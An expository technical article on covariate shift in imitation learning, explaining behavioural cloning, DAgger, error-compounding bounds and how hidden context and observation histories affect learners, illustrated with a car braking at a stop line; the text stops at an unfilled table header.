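# Covariate shift in imitation learning when the learner lacks context, and interactive training on full histories

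## Imitation learning, hidden context and histories

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the learner, learns a task by copying an expert that already does it well. The expert may be a person, a planning program or another trained model. Some papers call the expert a teacher or oracle and the learner a student. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives several reasons for training this way. A trained copy can act when no human is available, and it can run much faster than a slow planning program. Training it also tends to take far less computation than reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error over thousands or millions of steps. Imitation is still the dominant source of supervision in end-to-end driving, where one trained system turns sensor data into a driving plan, according to *Planning-Oriented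 End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose a car has to stop at a line. A human driver makes the approach many times while a computer records the sensor readings and the driver's braking, and a neural network learns to brake from the recordings. Assume at first that the driver and the network have exactly the same information.

### Policies, costs and cloning

The state s is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For the stopping car, that means its speed and its distance to the line. The action a is the deceleration requested through the brake pedal. A policy π is a rule that takes a state and returns an action, or a probability for each action. An episode is one approach to the line, and the horizon T is the number of steps in it.

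Each step carries a cost between 0 and 1, say 1 for every step the car spends past the line. Write dₜ(π) for the distribution of states at step t when π has driven from the start, and d(π) for the average of these distributions over the T steps. The total cost of a policy, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it, is then

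J(π) = T · E[cost(s, a)], with s from d(π) and a from π(s).

Lower is better. (Some papers use J for total reward, where higher is better.)

Whoever trains the learner often cannot observe these costs. What they have is the expert's behaviour, so they minimise a substitute: a loss ℓ(s, π) that measures how far π's action in state s departs from the expert's. Behavioural cloning does this on the recordings and nothing else. With π_E for the expert's policy and Π for the set of policies the learner can represent, it picks

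π_BC = the π in Π that minimises E[ℓ(s, π)], with s from d(π_E).

In practice the expectation is an average over recorded state-action pairs, so this is ordinary supervised learning and any standard method works. The expert is realizable if Π contains a policy that reproduces it exactly.

### The driver determines the states

The distribution in that formula is d(π_E), the states the expert reaches. The cost J depends on d(π), the states the learner reaches. At the first step the two agree, because nobody has acted yet. From then on the policy enters at every step:

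dₜ₊₁(s′) = Σ_s Σ_a dₜ(s) · π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a),

where P describes how the car responds to the brake. If the learner matched the expert perfectly in every state the expert visits, this recursion would keep it in those same states for the whole episode. A learner that matches the expert only approximately has no such protection.

Suppose the car approaches at 10 metres per second and the driver prefers to brake at 2.5 m/s². Stopping takes 10²/(2 × 2.5) = 20 metres, so the driver starts braking 20 metres before the line. At speed v and distance x from the line, the driver requests the deceleration that stops the car on the line, v²/(2x). This is always 2.5 m/s² during the driver's own braking, so a network can fit every recording perfectly with a cruder rule that requests 2.5 m/s² whenever the car is within 20 metres of the line.

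Suppose the learner brakes half a second late. It starts braking 15 metres from the line, still moving at 10 m/s, and at its usual 2.5 m/s² it crosses the line at 5 m/s. The human driver would have braked at about 3.3 m/s² from the same position, but no recording contains that correction because the human never braked late.

Statisticians call this kind of mismatch covariate shift, covariates being the inputs to a prediction. The usual reference for the term is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which was written with sample surveys in mind. Under the strict definition, the distribution of inputs differs between training and use, while the relation between an input and its correct output stays the same. The late car fits this definition because the driver's rule still holds at 15 metres and only the state is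 new. Many papers on imitation use the term more loosely, for any difference between training inputs and those in use.

In imitation learning, the learner's own actions produce the mismatch between training and test inputs, so the mismatch changes whenever the learner changes, unlike in a survey, where it exists before anyone fits a model. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, call this feedback-driven covariate shift.

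### Held-out error and error in use

The standard check in supervised learning is to measure the loss on recordings kept out of training. For a cloned driver, this held-out error averages the loss over d(π_E), while the error in use averages it over d(π), and the two need not be close. Driving researchers make roughly this distinction when they speak of open-loop and closed-loop evaluation.

Current driving models can do much worse when they control the car than when they are scored on logged driving. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) evaluated four leading models on turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short plans made from logged driving, the models' plans succeeded on 86–95% of turns under a strict rule. When the same models drove in photorealistic simulators, they passed 9–68% of turns under a more lenient rule, depending on the model and the simulator. NAVSIM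 tests only states on or near a human driver's path, so a model's mistakes never take it far from that path.

Those two figures come from different tests, which could in principle explain part of the gap. A tighter comparison in the same work keeps the model and the measure fixed. At logged positions inside junctions, the garage model's plans went outside a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames. When garage drove on from its own states, the figure was 12%.

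Offline scores can still be useful, depending on what they measure. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for the same driving systems on offline and closed-loop tests. Distance from the recorded human trajectory was a poor predictor of closed-loop driving score. Across seven systems, the rank correlation was −0.36, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the system with the smallest distance had the second-worst driving score. NAVSIM's composite score, which also accounts for collisions and progress, was a much better predictor, with a rank correlation of 0.90, although the sample was only eight systems. Even a score that ranks models almost correctly may reveal little about how often any of them will fail a turn, which someone deploying one needs to know.

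### Off-policy and on-policy imitation

Off-policy imitation trains the learner on situations the expert produced. Behavioural cloning is the plainest case. On-policy imitation trains it on situations the learner itself produced, and the target becomes

the π in Π that minimises E[ℓ(s, π)], with s from d(π).

The only change from cloning is that d(π) replaces d(π_E), so π now appears in both the loss and the distribution that supplies the data. The states needed to fit the policy can only be sampled by running that same policy. Ross and colleagues point out that the problem is non-convex even when the loss is convex, so one cannot simply apply a standard optimiser.

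On-policy methods avoid this problem by alternating between running the learner and refitting it. Unlike cloning, they require a safe place to run a half-trained driver and a training signal for states that appear in no recording. DAgger (dataset aggregation) gets this signal by having the expert label the states the learner reached. Other methods compare the learner's runs with the expert's recorded ones, usually in a simulator.

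### When the expert knows more than the learner

So far the driver and the network have had the same information, but real experts often have more than the learner. Suppose some mornings are icy, and on ice the car can brake at only 1 m/s². Stopping from 10 m/s now takes 50 metres. The driver notices frost on the verge and starts braking 50 metres out. The car's camera, aimed at the lane ahead, does not pick up the frost.

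At 50 metres and 10 m/s, the driver in the recordings now brakes on icy mornings and carries on otherwise, but the learner sees the same state in both cases. If half the mornings are icy, no rule based on distance and speed can agree with the driver in that state more than half the time, however many recordings there are. The expert is no longer realizable, because its action is not a function of the learner's input.

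This also happens in practice, often by design. In driving simulators, researchers commonly train a camera-based learner to copy an expert program that reads the exact position and speed of every road user from the simulator. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, describe such experts reacting to road users that the learner's sensors cannot detect. They restricted the expert to information the learner could plausibly have, made it more cautious where perception is poor, and retrained the same learner on a dataset of equal size. The learner's driving score on a benchmark of long routes rose from 22.5 to 34.1, although the expert drove no better than before. On a benchmark of short routes, the learner's score rose by only about one point.

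The formal model for the icy road is a contextual decision process. At the start of each episode the environment draws a context c from a fixed distribution p(c) and holds it until the episode ends. The context may affect how states change, so that the dynamics become P(s′ | s, a, c), and it may affect costs. The expert knows c and acts according to π_E(a | s, c). The learner never observes c. It acts on the history,

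hₜ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, sₜ),

which is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. Practical systems often keep only a fixed window of recent steps.

Histories help because they contain information about the hidden context. If the learner requests braking of 2.5 m/s² for half a second, its speed falls by 1.25 m/s on a dry road but by only 0.5 m/s on ice. The learner cannot distinguish the two cases from its present speed alone, but it can from its last few speeds and brake requests. The input must include past actions because a small drop in speed could result from either ice or light braking. However, including them risks latching, in which a cloned learner repeats its own previous actions because past actions predict the expert's next action so well.

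Terminology in this area is inconsistent. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced the model in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* under that name, and used a website's unidentified visitor as their example of a hidden context. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) applied it to imitation learning in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, with the expert acting on (s, c) and the learner on h, as above. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, call it a latent Markov decision process and list five other names. They also warn that "contextual decision process" often refers to problems where the context is visible. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016) use the phrase that way in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, where the context is whatever the agent observes at each step.

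### Fixed contexts and general partial observability

A problem is partially observable when the learner's observations do not determine the underlying state. In the general model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the hidden part of the state can change at every step. A contextual decision process is the special case in which the hidden part is a context c that stays fixed within an episode. It fits the POMDP definition if c is included in the state, as a component that no action alters. Models such as those in *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) fall between the two, because the context drifts during the episode according to its own dynamics.

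The learner needs more than the present state even when c is fixed. On the icy road, two cars at the same distance and speed can have different futures, and only their pasts distinguish them. A fixed context lets evidence accumulate, since each time the car brakes, the learner gets another measurement of the same ice. By contrast, when a child steps out of view behind a parked van, a driver sitting higher than the camera can still see the child for a moment, but by the next second the situation has changed. Swamy and colleagues restrict themselves to fixed contexts because, when hidden information keeps changing and each piece affects only a single step, a longer history doesn't help the learner refine its estimate.

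*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies an unrelated problem with a similar name, in which p(c) itself differs between the recordings and later use, for example when someone records in summer and deploys the learner in winter. In the stopping example, p(c) stays the same, and any shift comes from the learner's driving.

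### Two questions

Spencer and colleagues think that an unobserved cause of the expert's actions would show up as covariate shift and do damage even with unlimited data, but missing context can also cause error without any shift. At the first step of an episode, every policy faces the same distribution of states, yet a learner that cannot detect the ice already disagrees with the driver half the time. Covariate shift, strictly defined, also requires the expert's answer to a given input to stay the same. When the input is a history that omits c, the likely answer may depend on whether the expert or the learner did the earlier braking. The distinction matters in practice because covariate shift calls for training data from the learner's own situations, while a lack of information calls for a better sensor or a different expert.

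Methods that correct covariate shift over states may not work over histories when the expert acts on context c that the learner cannot see. Jiang and colleagues show that any POMDP becomes fully observed if the whole history is treated as the observation, so one could replace the state s with the history h in any of these algorithms and run it otherwise unchanged. The learner's input would then be complete, but the expert's labels would still depend on c, so the expert could label two identical histories with different actions. It is not obvious what a learner trained on such labels converges to, or whether it would drive well.

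## How DAgger corrects covariate shift when the state is visible

Suppose for now that the road is never icy, so the state s contains everything the driver uses. A cloned learner can still drift away from the recorded states, and how much worse it can drive as a result depends on which states we measure its errors in.

### How errors compound

Take a learner that disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. The loss ℓ here is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 if the two actions differ and 0 if they match. Over an episode of T steps, the chance that the learner leaves the expert's path at some point is at most Tε. Once it has left, it may be in states that no recording covers. In the worst case it then pays the maximum cost of 1 at every remaining step, at most T in all. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives

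J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε, where ε is the error rate on d(π_E).

Ross and colleagues credit this theorem to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the theorem allows an extra cost of up to 100. An episode of 100 steps cannot cost more than 100 anyway, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a learner with 99% accuracy on the recordings.

The bound is tight, because ε is an average over steps. A learner with ε = 0.01 might agree with the expert everywhere except in the first state of each episode, and if it can't recover from that one mistake, its cost is the full 100. A learner with an independent 1% chance of an unrecoverable mistake at each step has an expected cost of about 37. Halving the episode to 50 steps reduces that to about 11, less than a third, so even here the cost grows much faster than the episode length.

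### Counting errors on the learner's own states

Now let ε be the error rate on d(π), the states the learner itself reaches. Ross and colleagues bound the cost by replacing the expert with the learner one step at a time. Write Jₜ for the expected cost when the learner drives the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. Then J₀ is the expert's cost, J_T is the learner's, and

J(π) − J(π_E) = Σₜ (Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T.

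In both Jₜ and Jₜ₋₁ the learner drives up to step t, so the state at that step comes from dₜ(π). The expert drives after step t in both. The only difference is who acts at step t itself, and if the two would act alike there is no difference at all. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, in any state the learner reaches. Each term of the sum is then at most u times the chance of a disagreement at that step, which gives

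J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε, where ε is the error rate on d(π).

With T = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 1, the extra cost is at most 1.

The bounds of 100 and 1 use error rates measured on different states, so they do not show a hundredfold improvement for the same learner. A learner with 1% error on the expert's states could have 30% error on its own, and uTε would then be 30. The comparison shows how much more a low error rate guarantees when it is measured on the learner's own states. Spencer and colleagues blur this distinction when they restate the T²ε theorem with ε measured on the learner's states. Their version is true, since u can never exceed T, but it is a weaker form of the uTε bound and no longer describes cloning.

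The quantity u measures recoverability. If the car brakes half a second late and the human then takes over, there is no penalty, because braking at 3.3 m/s² still stops it at the line. But if the brakes can slow the car by at most 8 m/s², it needs 6.25 metres to stop from 10 m/s, and a learner that waits one more step at that distance will end up past the line whoever takes over. It is then penalized at every remaining step, so u is close to T and the uTε bound is no better than T²ε. If the learner is penalized only for disagreeing with the expert, u is at most 1, since the expert never disagrees with itself.

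Cloning can also do better than T²ε when the recordings are varied enough. Spencer and colleagues show that if the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, its extra cost is at most TCuε. They use this ratio to separate three regimes of covariate shift.

### Forward training

On-policy imitation is circular because the learner must do well on the states it visits, but those states depend on the policy it learns. Forward training, which Ross and Bagnell introduced, avoids this by training a separate policy for each time step. The expert labels the starting states, and π₁ learns from those labels. Then π₁ acts once, the expert labels the resulting states, and π₂ learns from those labels. In general, π₁, …, πₜ₋₁ act in turn to reach step t, and πₜ learns from the expert's labels there. Later policies can't change the distribution of states at step t, so each policy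 trains on the same distribution it will meet in use.

This method requires training T policies strictly in order, and there is no usable driver until the last one is finished. A ten-second approach at ten decisions per second would need 100 policies. Ross and colleagues consider this impractical for most real applications.

### DAgger, line by line

DAgger trains one policy for all time steps:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂₁.
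2. In round i, drive with the mixture πᵢ = βᵢπ_E + (1 − βᵢ)π̂ᵢ, so that the expert takes control a fraction βᵢ of the time.
3. Record the states that πᵢ visits over one or more episodes.
4. Ask the expert for its action in each of those states, whoever was driving at the time.
5. Add the labelled states to D and keep everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train π̂ᵢ₊₁ on the whole of D by ordinary supervised learning.
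7. After N rounds, return the π̂ᵢ with the best validation result, which here has to mean the lowest error on the states that π̂ᵢ reaches by itself.

In the stopping example, β₁ = 1, so the human drives the first round and π̂₂ is a plain clone that has learned the crude constant-braking rule. In round 2, π̂₂ brakes late, and the human supplies the missing label of 3.3 m/s² at 15 metres. The constant-braking rule no longer fits D, but v²/(2x) still does.

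The mixing rate β lets the expert take some of the actions in early rounds, when a poor learner acting alone may fill the dataset with situations that a better learner would never enter. The simplest schedule sets β to zero after the first round, and another lets it decay as βᵢ = pⁱ⁻¹. Letting the expert act too often defeats the purpose, because the states then come from the mixture instead of the learner. Ross and colleagues bound the distance between those two state distributions by 2Tβᵢ. The distance can't exceed 2, so for T = 100 the bound is uninformative until βᵢ drops below 1%. Their guarantee requires the average of the βᵢ to go to zero.

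### Why keeping all the data works

It is not obvious that this loop settles down, since each new policy changes the data for the next. The analysis uses online learning, a branch of learning theory in which a learner must commit to a policy πᵢ in each round before it sees that round's loss function. Ross and colleagues take the loss in round i to be

ℓᵢ(π) = E[ℓ(s, π)], with s from d(πᵢ).

An algorithm is no-regret if its average loss over N rounds exceeds that of the best single policy in hindsight by an amount γ_N that goes to zero as N grows. Follow-The-Leader is one such algorithm. It always picks the policy that would have done best on all rounds so far, which is what training on the whole of D does. For strongly convex losses, γ_N shrinks roughly as 1/N.

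Set β aside and let the learner do all the driving. Then ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) is the error of π̂ᵢ on its own states, the quantity in the uTε bound. Write ε_N for the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. The no-regret property gives

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π̂ᵢ) ≤ ε_N + γ_N.

The smallest of N numbers cannot exceed their average, so at least one policy in the sequence has error at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states. If ℓ is an upper bound on the 0–1 loss, then after a number of rounds proportional to uT, up to logarithmic factors, some policy satisfies

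J(π̂) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε_N + a constant.

This argument does not guarantee that ε_N, the error of the best policy in Π on all the states the learners visited, is small. If no policy in Π fits the expert's labels on those states, more rounds will not help. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also stresses that DAgger's bounds depend on the loss achievable at the visited states. For most current learners, the no-regret property is an assumption, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights.

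In an early experiment, Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer in Super Tux Kart, a racing game with a floating track that the kart can fall off. Training the controller on more laps of human driving did not improve it, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, which collected one lap per round, the controller never fell off after 15 rounds. With SMILe, an earlier method that mixes policies at random, it still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

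In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger players also reached those positions, but the expert labeled them, so the players learned to get free. A decaying β with p = 0.5 did slightly better than no mixing (3,030 against 2,980 units of distance per stage), probably because it kept the data from filling up with images of Mario stuck. Learning was much slower with p = 0.9.

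### Bad labels and unsafe driving

The expert in Mario was a planning program, which can label any state instantly and exactly. Human experts are less reliable. In a study in *DART* (Laskey, Lee and Goldberg, 2017), ten participants each trained a robot to separate objects on a table, and cloning beat DAgger. For DAgger, participants used a labelling interface to say afterwards what the robot should have done. They had to imagine the effects of their corrections, which they could have seen and adjusted to if they had been steering the robot. *DART* suggests that this may add systematic errors to the labels, which averaging over more data would not remove.

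Ten people and one task are not much evidence, and the kind of learner also seems to matter. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (2016), the original paper on this comparison, found that DAgger-style collection could be better for simple learners such as linear classifiers, but that this advantage could disappear for deep networks with enough data. I still would not assume that a person's retrospective labels are as good as their driving.

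Running a half-trained policy can also be dangerous. Laskey and colleagues had earlier used DAgger to teach a robot to reach for objects in clutter. The robot reached a 90% success rate but failed through most of its training. Such failures are tolerable on a tabletop but not on a public road, so driving policies are usually trained in a simulator with a program as the expert, which also removes the labelling problem.

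When a human expert supervises a real robot, several methods limit how often the learner acts alone or how much the person has to label. ThriftyDAgger, as *Physical AI* describes it, hands control to the human when the state looks unfamiliar or when the estimated chance of finishing the task drops. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) also has the robot ask for help only when it needs it. The safety of these methods depends on how well they estimate novelty and risk. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the learner finish each episode and then requests labels only for the unfamiliar states. This reduces labelling but does not improve safety during the episode, because the learner is in control throughout.

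Laskey and colleagues' method, DART, keeps the expert in control and adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions. The expert has to correct for them, so the recordings include recoveries. In four simulated locomotion tasks, DART matched DAgger with less computation. In a bed-making test with unfamiliar objects, the DART-trained robot covered 97% of the bed with the sheet, compared with 63% for one trained by behavior cloning. However, the disturbances have to resemble the errors the trained learner will make, and one has to estimate those errors in advance.

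### Does cloning really pay for long episodes?

A more basic objection is that cloning may not have the problem that DAgger solves. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study cloning with the log loss, which penalises the learner by −log π(a | s) for each recorded action a. They assume that the expert is realizable. For a deterministic expert, n recorded episodes and a finite class of |Π| policies, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner falls short of the expert by at most

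8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward or cost an episode can have. With costs up to 1 per step, R = T, so the loss grows linearly with the episode and not quadratically.

This does not contradict the T²ε theorem. One factor of T in that bound is the cost of a ruined episode, and the other comes from bounding the chance of a disagreement anywhere in the episode by Tε. Log losses summed over an episode give the negative log-probability of its whole sequence of actions, so minimising them directly controls the chance of any disagreement, which shrinks as 1/n with no factor of T. That chance is the same whether the learner or the expert drives, because both are in the same states until they first disagree.

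The comparable bound for DAgger is proportional to uT · log|Π| / n, which is no better unless u is well below 1. Foster and colleagues also construct a problem with two states, two actions and u = 1 in which every method, interactive or not, loses at least a constant times T/n. In their experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game Beamrider, the gap between clone and expert did not grow with episode length once they normalised the rewards.

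The result depends on using the same policy parameters at every time step, as nearly all practical learners do. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with T, so the quadratic penalty returns and DAgger has an advantage. The result also depends on the learner being able to match the expert's actions exactly. This is a problem for a brake pedal, where a request of 2.51 m/s² counts as a disagreement with 2.50, even if the difference is harmless.

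*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic. On these systems, any smooth, deterministic learner trained only on recordings can have an error in use that is exponentially larger in T than its error on the expert's states. This result need not hold for more complicated policies, including diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, and policies that commit to several actions at a time. It also need not hold when the recordings cover a wide enough spread of states. If the system itself is unstable, no method without interaction can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

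### When no available policy matches the expert

Hidden context breaks the realizability assumption. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse what happens without this assumption, and mention privileged information as one way it can fail. They compare the distribution of whole episodes under the learner with that under the expert, and measure how many times worse the learner is than the best policy in Π. For cloning with log loss, this factor grows at least in proportion to T, even with unlimited data, so long episodes again carry a penalty.

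DAgger does not automatically avoid error amplification that grows with T. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a factor of order T is unavoidable for any method that fits the expert one time step at a time, including Forward training. Their construction is rather special, since the best policy's error in it is only 2⁻ᵀ. Their standard is also stricter than the one behind uTε, because the learner has to do well under every possible cost function, including those where one mistake ruins the episode. Forward training keeps its uTε guarantee when mistakes are recoverable. An estimator that compares whole episodes reduces the factor to a constant, but nobody knows how to compute it efficiently for large policy classes. For one simple class of sequence models, they also prove that no efficient algorithm can reach a constant factor, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

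Interaction can still help for reasons mostly unrelated to episode length. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule. A behavior-cloning learner has to learn that rule, while a DAgger learner can get the first step wrong and learn the much simpler correction in the second step.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) introduce OVI, an algorithm that queries the expert on the learner's own states but does not try to copy every action. It needs only a model that can represent the expert's value function, which is the total reward to expect after each action if the expert continues from there. They prove that no method can learn efficiently from recordings alone under that assumption.

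They also tested the idea in four standard control tasks, with an expert network 64 neurons wide and learners from 2 to 64 neurons wide. Cloning and DAgger both did well when the learner was as wide as the expert, but got worse as the learner shrank. OVI still did well with a learner 2 neurons wide. Labels on the right states were not enough for DAgger when the network was too small to reproduce the expert's choices.

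### Cloning with unlimited data

This kind of theory leaves open how often cloning fails in practice from lack of data rather than for some other reason. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026) investigates this question with a set of simulated robot tasks. The scripted experts in these tasks imitate human demonstrators. Each expert picks a random plan and follows it smoothly, occasionally making a mistake and recovering. The simulator can generate new recordings throughout training, so a learner never runs short of data.

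On two of these tasks, policies that chose a new action from the current state at every step failed almost completely, even with unlimited data. Policies that committed to 25 actions at a time, half a second of movement, did far better. Compounding errors from more frequent choices do not seem to explain the whole gap, because a policy that also chose at every step, but from a state between 0 and 9 steps old, performed well too. Another cause seems to be that the expert follows a plan that the current state does not reveal. When Park and Levine made the expert draw a new plan at every step, the gap narrowed but did not close.

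Park and Levine's results also support measuring error on the learner's own states. Rescaling the inputs, which leaves their information unchanged, barely affected the training and validation losses but greatly changed the success rate. They then used the scripted expert to compute a new plan from the states each learner had reached, much as DAgger would, and compared the expert's actions with the learner's. This error tracked success better than validation error did. The measure is imperfect because a new plan can differ from the learner's action when both are reasonable.

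A learner's recent past can help it infer the plan when the current state is not enough. Park and Levine gave learners a window of 25 states, and the learners predicted the expert's actions more accurately than before but performed worse.

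## Telling whether missing context causes the errors

A learner can predict the expert well and still do the task badly, as Park and Levine's learners did, for several reasons. There may be too few recordings, or the network may be too small to represent the expert. The expert may never have shown how to recover from the learner's mistakes, or it may have acted on something the learner cannot see. More recordings fix only the first problem, so it helps to identify the cause before choosing a remedy.

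### Four measurements

The first check is the mismatch between learner and expert on held-out recordings. If it is high, the learner cannot yet predict the expert even in states the expert visits. A low mismatch is less informative because the recordings cover only those states.

Hidden context makes a low value even less reassuring. Suppose the learner on the sometimes icy road sees its full history, makes ten decisions a second and starts 50 metres from the line. At the first decision in each recording, the driver brakes if the road is icy and carries on otherwise, so the learner has to guess. After that, the driver's earlier actions show whether the road is icy. An approach takes 100 decisions on ice and 70 on a dry road, so a 50% chance of one wrong guess per approach is an error rate of about 0.6%.

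In use, the learner guesses whether to brake at 50 metres, and on a quarter of all mornings it carries on although the road is icy. Every recording in which the car carries on at that point comes from a dry road, so the learner keeps driving as if the road were dry. It brakes at 20 metres and crosses the line at almost 8 m/s. The average error does not show this, but a breakdown by time step does, because a disagreement at the first step cannot come from drift.

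The next test is to run the learner, ask the expert what it would have done in the situations the learner reached, and compare its answers with the learner's actions. The expert needs to know the context of each episode when it answers. Spencer and colleagues want this on-policy mismatch to become the standard measure of success in imitation benchmarks. If it is low and the task still goes badly, the cause is probably the expert or a loss that gives too little weight to serious mistakes. If it is much higher than the held-out mismatch, the learner is reaching situations it handles worse. With hidden context, even the best possible learner will disagree with the expert early in an episode, so the mismatch should not be expected to reach zero. A mismatch that falls as the episode goes on suggests that the learner is working out the context.

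The next step is to repeat both measurements with more recordings and a larger network. If the held-out mismatch eventually stops falling no matter how much one increases either, the input lacks information the expert uses or the expert acts partly at random. In a simulator, one can test for missing context directly by adding the hidden context to the learner's input and retraining. If the mismatch disappears, the learner was missing that context.

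The final test is to add history to the input and measure how each mismatch changes. Swamy and colleagues ran a controlled version of this test, in which a simulated running robot had to hold a target speed that changed from episode to episode. The expert saw the target, while the learner saw only whether the robot was currently above or below it. Adding the last five time steps to the learner's input lowered the average reward of a learner trained by behavioral cloning, but did not sharply lower that of a learner trained with DAgger.

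| Mismatch on held-out recordings | Mismatch on the learner's own situations | Effect of more data and a larger network | Effect of adding history | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The learner's own mismatch falls | Little | Too few recordings |
| High | High | Both fall, mostly from the larger network | Little | Network too small |
| Low | High | None | Little | No recoveries in the recordings |
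| High | High | None | Both fall | Missing context that the history supplies |
| High | High | None | Held-out mismatch falls, the learner's own does not | Missing context, plus a learner that copies its past actions |

These are rules of thumb, and real learners often have more than one fault. The icy road example does not fit the table neatly, because the car's present speed shows whether the driver has been braking, so the average held-out mismatch is low even without history. Only the 50% disagreement at the first step reveals the missing context.

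One can also look for copying without querying an expert. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone, once for the expert and once for a clone that saw two successive observations. The clone was easier to predict in all six simulated robot tasks. The squared error for the clone was about a third of that for the expert on HalfCheetah, an eighth on Hopper and less than a thirtieth on Humanoid. Clones that were much more predictable than their experts also tended to earn less reward, and some cloned HalfCheetahs never started moving from rest. The measure isn't conclusive by itself, since a learner that only smooths out noise in the expert's actions would also be easier to predict.

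History can hurt a learner even when copying past actions is not the main cause. *MOON* (2026) studies agents that navigate by camera while following written instructions, and finds that their stored visual history does harm once they have left the route. Replacing the history with copies of the current frame, or with noise, left most of that harm in place. These replacements contain no record of past actions, so copying cannot be the main explanation there. The same substitution is worth trying whenever history hurts a learner.

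### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer and colleagues classify imitation problems by whether the learner can represent the expert and how well the recordings cover the situations the learner encounters. In the easy regime, the learner can represent the expert. Its error goes to zero with enough data, so cloning is sufficient.

In the middle regime, which they call Goldilocks, no available policy matches the expert, but the expert's recordings include every state the learner will reach. Let w(s) be the probability of state s under d(π) divided by its probability under d(π_E), and let C be the largest value of w(s). The learner's error on its own states is then

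E[ℓ(s, π)], with s from d(π) = E[w(s) · ℓ(s, π)], with s from d(π_E) ≤ Cε,

where ε is the error on the expert's states. Putting Cε into the uTε bound gives an extra cost of at most TCuε. The T²ε bound still applies too, so the guarantee is the smaller of the two. With T = 100, ε = 0.01, u = 1 and C = 5, cloning costs at most 5 more than the expert instead of 100. The ratio stops helping once Cu reaches T. Within this regime a simulator can replace further questions to the expert, which is the basis of their ALICE algorithms.

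In the hard regime, C is infinite because the learner reaches states the expert never visits. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a drone learning to fly through a forest from an expert who never enters certain parts of it. Cloning can then do worse than the expert by up to T²ε, even with unlimited recordings. If mistakes are recoverable, training on expert labels for the learner's own states lowers this bound.

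Missing context rules out the easy regime, at least early in an episode. *Learning by Cheating*, a set of lecture slides by Bagnell, describes a case in which the expert becomes realizable over time, as the learner's history grows. Until then, the regime depends on C. Because the expert's action depends on the context as well as the state, C has to compare how often the learner and the expert encounter each combination of history and context.

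On the icy road, the learner and the driver each carry on at 50 metres on half of all mornings. Their histories at that point look the same, so the ratio over histories alone is 1, and a monitor for unfamiliar inputs would not flag anything. But the driver never carries on when there is ice, so the ratio for carrying on and ice together is infinite.

The density ratio would be finite if the driver were careless and overlooked the frost in, say, 1% of decisions. Ice and one missed decision would then occur together on 0.5% of mornings in the recordings and on 25% with the learner, a ratio of 50. For two missed decisions in a row, the ratio is about 5,000, far above T. Bagnell likewise says that the density ratio explodes when a learner clones from histories. The effect of the driver's mistakes fits an observation by Swamy and colleagues that in a simple choice task with a hidden correct answer,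 clones succeeded over a wider range of settings when the expert made more mistakes.

### Why standard benchmarks do not reveal the problem

Researchers usually test imitation methods on a few simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a jointed figure run. Spencer and colleagues trained plain clones on seven such tasks, using 25 expert episodes for each, and averaged the results over seven runs. On Hopper, a one-legged jumper, the clone scored 3,258 against the expert's 3,554. On HalfCheetah it scored 4,605 against 4,487. On Ant, the worst case, it scored 3,353 against 4,186, with large differences between episodes or runs.

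These tasks fall in the easy regime. The expert and the learner are similar neural networks that receive the same list of joint positions and velocities, so the learner has all the context it needs without using its history. A method that would fail badly with hidden context can do well on these tasks, and a method designed to handle hidden context has almost no room to show an improvement.

Wen and colleagues used several of the same tasks but let the learner see only joint positions. The table gives each learner's reward as a percentage of its expert's. The first column of figures uses Spencer and colleagues' results, and the others use Wen and colleagues'.

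| Task | Clone, everything visible | Clone, positions only | Clone, positions from two time steps | DAgger, positions only in each observation, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
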